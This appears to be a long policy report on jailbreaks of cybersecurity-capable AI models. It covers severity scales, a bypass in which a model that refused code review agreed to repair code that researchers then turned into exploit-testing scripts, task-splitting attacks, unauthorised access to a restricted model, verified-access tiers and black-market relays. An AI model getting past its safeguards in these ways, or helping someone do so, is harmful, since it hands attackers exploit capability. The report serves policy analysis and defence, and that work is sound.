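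The main criterion CNAS adds is depth. A jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer is much less useful to a hacker than one that keeps working while the model spends hours breaking into a network. The CJS scale has no separate score for this, although Anthropic notes under breadth that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. CNAS has no direct equivalent of the CJS scale's ease of weaponisation. Its criteria apply to any danger, including biological weapons, while Anthropic's draft covers only hacking.

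The CNAS ladder of responses starts with a patch, followed by a broader correction of the safeguards, then limiting access to users with verified identities, and finally cutting off the public. Officials can also help likely victims strengthen their systems. This option is easy to overlook when arguing about who may use a model, and it would also help against attackers using any other model.

CNAS says that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but it doesn't say which combinations of ratings call for which response, such as when officials should move from a patch to verified access. Two officials could agree on all four ratings and still choose different responses.

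### The June bypass on both scales

Katie Moussouris is one of the few outsiders to have described the Amazon researchers' report in any detail. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

According to her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several more steps and was done partly by hand. Anthropic describes one of the results as code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.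 Both descriptions may well refer to the same thing, since a common way to test a repair is to attack it.

The table lists the criteria side by side and gives a rough rating for the bypass. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS has published a score for it.

| Question | CJS criterion | CNAS criterion | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing, if Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same; officials haven't published their evidence |
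| How many tasks does it cover? | Breadth | Universality | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| How long a task can it sustain? | None | Depth | Unknown |
| How easily does it become an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | None | Probably low, since people did several steps by hand |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Low while Amazon kept it confidential, higher once Anthropic had described it in public |

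If Anthropic is right about the first row, the bypass is CJS-0 and the other rows don't matter. If the gain was slight instead, and breadth and ease also score 1 on a scale of 0 to 4, the total is between 3 and 7 out of 16, depending on discoverability. A confidential report scores 0 for discoverability, but Anthropic's 12 June statement, which argued that the technique was harmless, also summarized it in half a sentence.

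The same facts point to a patch, the lowest rung on the CNAS ladder. Officials went straight to the highest rung. To justify that, they would have needed evidence of a much more dangerous result in the first row.

Such evidence may exist, because the tests in the report couldn't settle the question. Researchers can use planted flaws to check whether a safeguard fails, since they know the right answers in advance. But many other models can also find easy flaws, so finding them is a poor measure of capability gain. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and almost any human. The danger would be far greater if the same technique got Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether anyone tried it on harder flaws,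 or whether the classifiers would have blocked those attempts.

Anthropic's own rules also make the bypass look a little worse than "minor". Its list of what Fable 5 should block puts finding flaws that other models can find in a low-risk category, but writing exploits in a high-risk one. Attackers can build working attacks from public reports of flaws, so Anthropic blocks automatic exploit-writing even where the flaw is well known. The one demonstration in the Amazon report belongs in the high-risk category if it was an exploit, but not if it was only a test for a repair.

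### The cost to defenders

Moussouris's larger complaint, beyond severity, is that the behaviour in the report is what defenders need most from a model: finding a flaw, fixing it, and writing a test to confirm that the fix works. She thinks no developer can remove this behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. A restriction also takes a tool from people who obey it but does little to hinder attackers, who can use foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and which US export controls don't reach.

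Nearly 80 security executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the White House to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the letter describes Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and says Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. Moussouris, who signed the letter, says her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of how serious the bypass was.

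If attackers lose little without Fable 5 because other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to those models too. The letter's signatories can't consistently claim both that Fable 5 offers nothing special and that losing it is a disaster.

Even so, the shutdown took away everything honest users did with the model, while an attacker lost only the one kind of help the bypass gave. Switching models is also harder for a company than for a criminal, since the company may have contracts, security reviews and rules against sending its code to a Chinese service.

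The case for keeping Mythos 5 available is clearer. Anthropic had given it to selected defenders with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. The order still covered both models. By Anthropic's account, nothing else on the market matched Mythos 5 at this work, and ordinary attackers had no approved way to use it. Taking it offline deprived defenders of an advantage and did nothing about the jailbreak. Only a separate worry, such as foreign intelligence services getting into a partner's account, could explain including Mythos 5 in the order.

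Moussouris does not estimate how many flaws went unfixed during the 19 days, and officials have not estimated how many attacks they prevented.

#### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Moussouris has seen an export control go wrong in this way before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. Moussouris says the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws, responding to attacks and coordinating a defence. A security team that found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to send the company the details, while attackers were free to exploit the flaw. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

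The comparison fits in one respect. In both cases officials tried to control a dangerous use by restricting a tool that defenders share with attackers, and the restriction applied to both groups. But the June order lasted less than three weeks and covered two products, whereas the Wassenaar wording threatened the exchange of information across a whole profession. The Wassenaar wording was fixed by exempting defenders, and the other controls stayed in place. That history supports a narrower rule at least as well as it supports no rule. Commerce's letter of 26 June, which let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, was a small step towards a narrower rule.

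In a second essay, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds the example of the 1990s export controls on strong encryption. The controls led companies to ship browsers and web services with weak encryption, which made it easier for criminals to steal data. She uses the comparison partly to warn that if American developers make their models overcautious for fear of an export order, their customers will get a worse defensive tool, as they once got a worse browser.

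#### Chokepoints

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, objects to the use of export controls. It argues that they work on physical goods because the goods pass through places where someone can check them. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number, assess the building that houses it, and visit to see that the buyer is using it as promised. A model in the cloud has no serial number or building to inspect, and a user can open an account with an email address and a form that doesn't ask about nationality. The June order also didn't stop an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad.

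The R Street argument shows why a rule based on nationality is hard to enforce, but it overstates the lack of control. Every request to Fable 5 has to go through Anthropic or one of a few cloud companies, so access can be cut off centrally. Anthropic shut out the entire world within hours, and no customs service could do the same with chips already in foreign hands. But the company had no way to sort users by nationality. The argument therefore counts against selective restrictions more than against a complete withdrawal.

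#### The cost of the patch

Moussouris doesn't fully agree with Anthropic either. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, she complained that the new classifier's extra false alarms were slowing defenders down, as she had predicted. She wants to keep some safeguards but drop those most likely to obstruct defensive work. She also expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic has since widened access, and by November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was inviting organisations to apply for the less restricted model through Anthropic's verification programmes.

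The case for keeping a model available therefore includes two different policies on patching. Anthropic would patch even a borderline jailbreak and accept some false alarms. Moussouris would leave this one unpatched because she regards the behaviour as legitimate. The CJS scale seems to support her position, since the bypass needed no patch if it really was CJS-0. Anthropic built one anyway because a low score would have helped little while the order was in force.

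### Who does the grading

A severity scale depends on honest scoring, but under Anthropic's draft the developer would rate failures of its own product, and a high rating could cost it sales or lead to another order. Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, which gives some protection, but not if the company has already set the four scores too low.

Resilient Cyber compares this to letting software vendors maintain the scoring system for their own flaws. It recommends moving the scale to an outside body, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP already had a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, NIST and the NSA. The article's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral.

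CNAS proposes that the government grade severity through a standing process, in which CAISI and the NSA would take in reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Officials would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Government grading removes the developer's conflict of interest but can introduce another. The R Street Institute points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let agencies use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People would therefore have reason to suspect a low score from Anthropic or a high one from the administration. Publishing the tests would help in either case, because other experts could repeat them.

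Ordinary software security also shows the risk of relying on a single score. For nearly two decades, companies have rated flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as an example to follow. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The score left out whether anyone was exploiting the flaw and whether attackers could reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

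The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four criteria covers where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A rater would have to guess the setting for a public model like Fable 5, which customers connect to all sorts of systems. The CNAS criterion of depth partly fills this gap by separating conversation from long agent tasks, but it doesn't account for what the agent can access.

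### Before anyone knows the severity

Nobody had rated the bypass when officials acted on 12 June, and a severity scale gives no guidance until someone has. Anthropic promises immediate mitigation only "upon confirmation of severity", and neither proposal has a level for unassessed jailbreaks.

The CNAS process would at least shorten the wait. A team that already has the equipment and contacts to try a technique on several models can get a first estimate of what it unlocks much sooner than officials who must arrange everything by phone. A provisional rating based on the worst plausible case would cover the period before that estimate, provided that it lapsed after a few days unless testing confirmed it, but neither draft includes one. Such a rating could support the kind of short emergency withdrawal that officials had in mind without letting the withdrawal last for weeks.

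An early rating can also be too low because people may extend a jailbreak after finding it. CNAS reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by agents within days. In that time, its depth rating rose from the lowest level to the highest. A government that rated it only on the first day would have missed the change. However, CNAS doesn't describe what the jailbreak unlocked, and Anthropic maintained on 30 June that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor.

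The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested breadth by combining well-known jailbreak techniques and counting how many of five dangerous fields each resulting universal jailbreak worked in. Most of those found by combining techniques at random worked in only one field, while expert-guided searches found many more that worked in three or more. These results come from only two models, the only ones on which the testers found any universal jailbreaks, and they compare two ways of searching rather than tracking one narrow jailbreak as it broadened. They do suggest that a skilled team can get broader jailbreaks from the same public techniques, which is a reason to rate a technique by what experts can do with it as well as by what the first reporter did.

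Narrow results can also add up when an attacker splits a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. Before the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking its safeguards with more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks, and according to Anthropic, ten of them involved this kind of splitting. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help, though it doesn't report testing this. Each answer alone would score close to zero on every criterion, so a rater has to look at the whole chain.

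CNAS handles this problem better than Anthropic does because its process has officials reproduce an attack "and its variants", which means looking for the wider version before rating it. Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise a level when a jailbreak combines with other open findings, but it doesn't require anyone to search for them. The draft's Log4Shell example shows a rating falling over time as other tools catch up. A rating can also rise as attackers learn, so to be workable, either scale would need to set a date for rating the jailbreak again.

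### The scale since July

Anthropic invited comments on the draft and opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't appear to have changed the four criteria since. They are the same in its 1 September system card for Fable 5.1, where it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or the related Claude Opus 5. Three weeks later it reported the same for Opus 5.5. No other developer or government agency appears to have adopted the scale.

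Anthropic has itself made only limited use of the CJS scale. The September card gives no CJS level for any of the 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported. "No critical jailbreak" is also a weak assurance by itself, because there could still be a jailbreak at the next level down, which the company calls high. If Anthropic published the level of each finding and the four scores behind it, outsiders could check the grading and see whether the scale gives consistent results.

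The same card describes a policy change relevant to the June dispute. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. In July Anthropic still aimed to block the search for any flaw that other widely available models couldn't find. By September it was deciding what to block according to who benefits. It allows searches of source code because defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect. Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit writing and searches for flaws in finished programs, which are more often all that attackers have.

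## The case for verified access to the most dangerous capabilities

Blocking a model from writing exploits also affects people who write them for work, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems and show what a criminal could do. Verified access is a compromise between loosening the safeguards for everyone, which would also help criminals, and leaving the testers to find another tool. The general model stays open to the public with strict safeguards, and only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use the dangerous capabilities.

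Verified access is still an access restriction, but the developer sets it up before anyone finds a jailbreak. The developer can then check people one at a time as they apply, rather than rushing to sort millions of existing customers once one is discovered.

Verified access also restricts a particular ability rather than the whole model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a planned programme for biologists, who would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its hacking safeguards on. Someone who fails the check, or never applies, can still use the model for everything else. Under the June order, by contrast, a French engineer couldn't have used Fable 5 at all.

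### Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing in April 2026, and on 2 June it announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice of partners mainly by what they protect. Many supply power, water or healthcare, or maintain code that other organisations depend on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't examine the selection.

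By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that about 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced the risk enough.

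Security teams now apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, which originally covered only Anthropic's less powerful models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating a break-in or analysing malware. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

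The checks get stricter with each tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* tells every applicant to have a photo ID ready and expect a request for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A company's in-house red team, staff who test its systems by attacking them, must name the team's leader and provide evidence of the team's work and the company's security programme. Anthropic works with the US government to review each application for Specialized Access. All three tiers still prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and damage to the physical world.

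Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many applicants it has admitted. Its last public figure is the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations in June.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber. Daybreak Blue makes some general models refuse less often during defensive work. Daybreak Red also unlocks models specialised for hacking, although the strongest of them, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. To apply, organisations describe their security work and intended uses. OpenAI says individuals must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key.

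OpenAI also considers how strong the model is. It keeps the standard safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, under Blue and relaxes them only under Red. A Blue user who wants fewer refusals has to choose a weaker model.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit |
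| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models | No published limit |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised hacking models, penetration testing, exploit development | No published limit |

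OpenAI has disclosed more about how many people use its programme. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported on 3 September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June was a different kind of restriction. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Officials approved customers case by case, and it was unclear what criteria they used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how many customers were approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how the approved list covered the ordinary models as well as the versions with relaxed safeguards, so an unapproved customer couldn't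 use GPT-5.6 even to summarise a contract.

Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments got the models. The June order rested on the same argument for buying time, but here it was applied before launch, when no customer yet depended on the model. The preview was also temporary. Ordinary customers can now use GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Cyber requires Daybreak Red. OpenAI thus replaced its restriction on the whole model with verified access to the most dangerous abilities.

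### What a check can show

Developers can check six main things about a user. Most of them reveal little about what the user intends to do.

| What the developer checks | What it shows about intent | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Nothing directly, but it makes a ban or a prosecution easier | People with no accepted document, or who can't safely give their name |
| Payment | Almost nothing | Volunteers who use free plans |
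| Location | Very little | Defenders in regions the programme doesn't serve |
| Employer | Something, if the employer does security work and has a reputation to lose | Freelancers and new firms |
| Nationality | Very little about an individual, though it may suggest ties to a foreign state | Foreign defenders, including the developer's own staff |
| Purpose | The most, if someone else can confirm it | Newcomers with no past work to show |

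Purpose matters so much because an attack on a bank's network is a lawful penetration test if the bank asked for it and a crime otherwise. Anthropic therefore requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. A dishonest applicant could falsely confirm this, so Anthropic also asks for evidence that is harder to fake, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. It prefers documents it can verify with the issuer.

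These requirements favour established organisations. A freelance tester can't apply for Red Team Access, even with twenty years' experience, but a junior employee at a large testing firm can use it after a background check. A small firm must normally be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. A younger firm can qualify with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

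Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. That is probably long enough to confirm that an applicant exists and does security work, but not to investigate their motives. This lower tier therefore depends more on monitoring and enforcement after approval. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, unless they have an exemption, and can withdraw access at any time. Verifying identity makes a withdrawal harder to evade, provided the user can't return through a reseller or a false account.

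Checks also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the applicant. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals because of an error in its own verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain why it failed. Daybreak also isn't available in every region, so someone defending a hospital where it isn't offered can't get access, however good their evidence is.

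Neither company lists citizenship among its published conditions, but identity documents often show it. Either company could therefore apply a nationality rule to its approved users much more easily than Anthropic could to the general public in June. However, each company already knows something more useful about those users than their nationality.

### A jailbreak of the public version

The main weakness of verified access is that the public model usually still has the dangerous capabilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, again share one underlying model, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak of Fable can skip identity verification and still get roughly what Mythos users get.

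Less powerful public models have the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public model Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skills. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, scores 61.7%. By this measure, a complete jailbreak of Opus 5.5 would be more useful to an attacker than approved access to Mythos 5.1.

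The earlier sum can be adapted to show how much depends on the safeguards. Let H now be the daily harm if everyone could use the model without safeguards. Suppose a share v of the would-be misuse comes from people who could pass the check or take over an approved account. The public version's safeguards stop a share s of the rest, and e is still the share of harm that would happen anyway. The combination of strict safeguards and verified access then prevents

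H × (1 − v) × s × (1 − e).

If v = 0.05 and s = 0.9 (invented numbers, like the earlier ones), the arrangement stops 85.5% of the misuse, before allowing for e. If a universal jailbreak cuts s to 0.2, the arrangement stops only 19%. Making the check five times as good, with v = 0.01, would raise that to just 19.8%. A developer in this position should repair the safeguards before asking users for more documents.

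By the same calculation, the safeguards would stop 90% of the misuse if Anthropic blocked the ability for everybody, compared with 85.5% under the verified tier. The tier therefore lets slightly more misuse through in return for giving defenders the ability. But it may reduce misuse indirectly, because a developer can make the public version's safeguards much stricter if the people who most need the blocked tasks have another way to do them.

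The safeguards on Fable 5 did well against known jailbreak techniques. One outside tester tried harmful single requests, with and without 30 public techniques, and Anthropic reported that the model complied with none. Skilled testers with time to invent new techniques are harder to stop. AISI, which had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a brief testing period before launch.

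A developer could avoid the weakness by giving verified users a separately trained model with dangerous abilities that the public model lacks. OpenAI's specialised models may partly do this. However, OpenAI described one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as having its "most permissive behavior", which suggests that the main difference was how often it refused. Complete separation would require removing the dangerous abilities from the public model or never training it to have them.

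If the public version is jailbroken, a verified tier still gives officials a milder emergency measure, one rung below a complete cut-off on the CNAS ladder. They can withdraw the public version and let approved defenders keep theirs, which the June order at first did not do. A developer can do this quickly only if it has already verified people.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

An attacker can also use the access given to trusted users, which requires no jailbreak. Two reports from 2026 describe this happening with Mythos, and the evidence for each is very different.

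The more serious claim is that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, a suspicion that reportedly helped prompt the June order. Albergotti relied on one unnamed person for this claim. It was unclear how officials had learned of the access, which organisation was involved or how it got in. Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China, and it replied that officials hadn't raised the matter in the jailbreak talks. Neither point settles whether the access took place. A group that had taken over a partner's account would already be breaking Anthropic's rules.

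If the claim is true, it changes the case for including Mythos 5 in the June order. Patching Fable 5 would not have stopped a group that was already using Mythos 5, the less restricted model. Officials would have needed to find and close the account the group was using, or withdraw Mythos 5 until they had.

The evidence for the smaller breach is better. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access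 when the story came out.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the company had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation, so the incident is still a well-supported press report. No developer seems to have publicly confirmed a case of unauthorised access to a restricted model in 2026.

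The group apparently got in with help from someone who had a legitimate connection to Anthropic. An identity check on customers wouldn't have stopped that person. Anthropic's newer rules address part of the problem by requiring organisations with Red Team Access to run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. Approved organisations must also replace their access keys at least every seven days, so stolen credentials expire sooner. But these rules apply to customers, and the April group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

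### Admitting more defenders

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced hacking tools to protect themselves. If the number were 200,000, the 2,000 organisations and workspaces in Daybreak would be 1% of it. A programme that small mostly protects its members and the people who use their software. A water company outside the programme faces the same attackers without the tools.

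Every new member also adds accounts for someone to steal. Suppose each organisation has a one in a thousand chance each year of letting an attacker into its account, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 18%. With 2,000 it is about 86%, and with 200,000 there would be around 200 breaches a year. Monitoring might end most of them quickly, but a programme large enough to cover everyone who needs it can't rely on keeping every attacker out.

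Both companies are trying to spread the benefit without giving everyone direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how, in August, the company let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. Verified security firms can also apply to use Claude on their clients' behalf, but the clients may receive only finished work that the firms' staff have reviewed. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services built on its Daybreak models.

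A hospital can then get its code checked without employing anyone who qualifies for Red Team Access, and a thief who breaks into the hospital's account can't ask the model to plan an attack. The thief could still read the list of unrepaired flaws, so the hospital has to protect the list and fix the flaws.

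## Do excluded users return through resellers and false accounts?

A hospital that fails an identity check will probably do without the model, but a thief can try to buy access from someone who passed. How often this works determines r, the share of the covered misuse that a restriction actually keeps out. The earlier example used an invented value of 0.5 for r.

An older restriction offers some evidence of how often excluded users return, which can't be measured from the June shutdown. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, so people there have had years to find ways around a rule based on location.

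### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest documented case. According to the company, three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected Claude's answers to train their own models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

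The laboratories reached the model through relays, businesses that sell access to a developer's model and pass on their customers' requests. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. It mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

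Anthropic competes with all three companies and has long argued for export controls, so it has an interest in this story. It says it traced each campaign with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Even if its account is correct, the figures can't be used to calculate r, because they cover only the users who got in and not those who gave up. They do show that the block failed to stop three well-funded organisations from getting millions of answers, so r was close to 0 for users like these.

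Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it described as the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Abuse of the security research route complicates verified access, because a programme that relaxes the rules for defenders also attracts people who pretend to be defenders.

### The resale market

Relays also serve ordinary customers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to one occupant of an office building in the city's Haidian district, six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

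Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) covers a survey of 100 relays, 40% of which accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above their normal level in the days after American companies launched new models. Customers rushing to try each new model could explain the rise, but Chainalysis can't confirm the cause. The company sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it benefits if people see this market as a threat.

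The market's structure makes it hard to close. The researcher Zilan Qian described it in the newsletter ChinaTalk as a supply chain in which each business handles only one or two steps, such as creating accounts or selling to the public. When a developer bans an account, the rest of the chain keeps operating, and a new relay can appear within hours. Qian found Claude on sale in China for about 10% of the official price, according to Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026).

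That price is surprising. If the block made Claude scarce in China, access should cost more there than in the United States. Some sellers probably get their supply cheaply, for instance by abusing academic discounts, and others may be selling something that isn't Claude.

### What the buyer gets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked what these services deliver. They call them "shadow APIs", after the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which software sends requests to a model. They first examined the published code of papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They found 17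 services used in 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China where developers restrict access.

They tested three of the 17 services closely. Each sold the same eight models, making 24 endpoints (one model sold by one service). In the main test, a kind of fingerprinting, the researchers asked each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. The method was right 96% of the time on endpoints they had set up themselves. Of the 24 commercial endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed the test.

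By this test, 15 of the 18 endpoints that sold models from OpenAI or Google gave the buyer some model from the American company named on the label. Seven of the 18 failed, but four of those matched a different model from the same company, in some cases a stronger one than the buyer had ordered. The other three matched small Chinese models that anyone can download. The remaining six endpoints sold models from DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese, and four of them failed. The total of 11 failures in 24 endpoints therefore doesn't show that nearly half of all buyers never reach a restricted model.

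The results for the most powerful models were mixed. Two of the three services selling GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in the test, seemed to supply a small Chinese model instead. All three services selling Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to supply the real model.

These services can also provide a weakened version of the real model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but it scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions there, compared with about 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services cut the model's reasoning time to save money.

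They also tried published jailbreaks. The most effective one against Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the relays. In a few other cases, the relay's answers were more harmful than the official ones. So an attacker who has perfected a jailbreak on the official service can't be sure it will work as well through a relay.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, and don't extend the results to the other 14. The tests ran between September and December 2025. Buyers who paid more didn't get a more faithful copy. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

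#### Twenty relays in October 2026

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 relays. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and cheaper substitutes often miss. They asked each question five times and compared the results with the official service's. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.

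This gap between cheap and expensive relays may be due to chance. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Wu and colleagues also didn't pick the relays at random. They found candidates by asking chatbots, reading community lists and searching the web in English, and added more after a small pilot study. They accepted only relays with an English interface that took a credit card or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. Those conditions leave out many relays that a buyer in China would use.

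Some differences were large. One cheap relay answered 41% of the questions for Claude Opus 5 correctly, while the official service got them all right. But a difference doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model, because hidden instructions or other settings can also make answers worse. A relay can also pass the test while swapping models. In a simulation where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected this only 4% of the time.

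Relays also change over time. The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine combinations differed from the official service both times, 19 showed no difference either time, and the result changed for seven.

In the first round, 22 of the 36 combinations showed no detectable difference. This and the fingerprinting results suggest that a buyer who tries a relay has a better than even chance of reaching something like the advertised model. Both studies tested models that their developers sell to the public elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of relays claiming to sell Mythos 5 or another model reserved for vetted users.

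#### Trying again

Fake models keep some excluded users out, though a persistent buyer can get past them. Let a be the share of the excluded misuse that comes from people willing to try a relay, and g the chance that a relay gives them the real model. Then

r = 1 − a × g.

If a = 0.8 and g = 0.6, r is 0.52, close to the 0.5 in the earlier example. The values of a and g are invented, though g is in line with the two studies.

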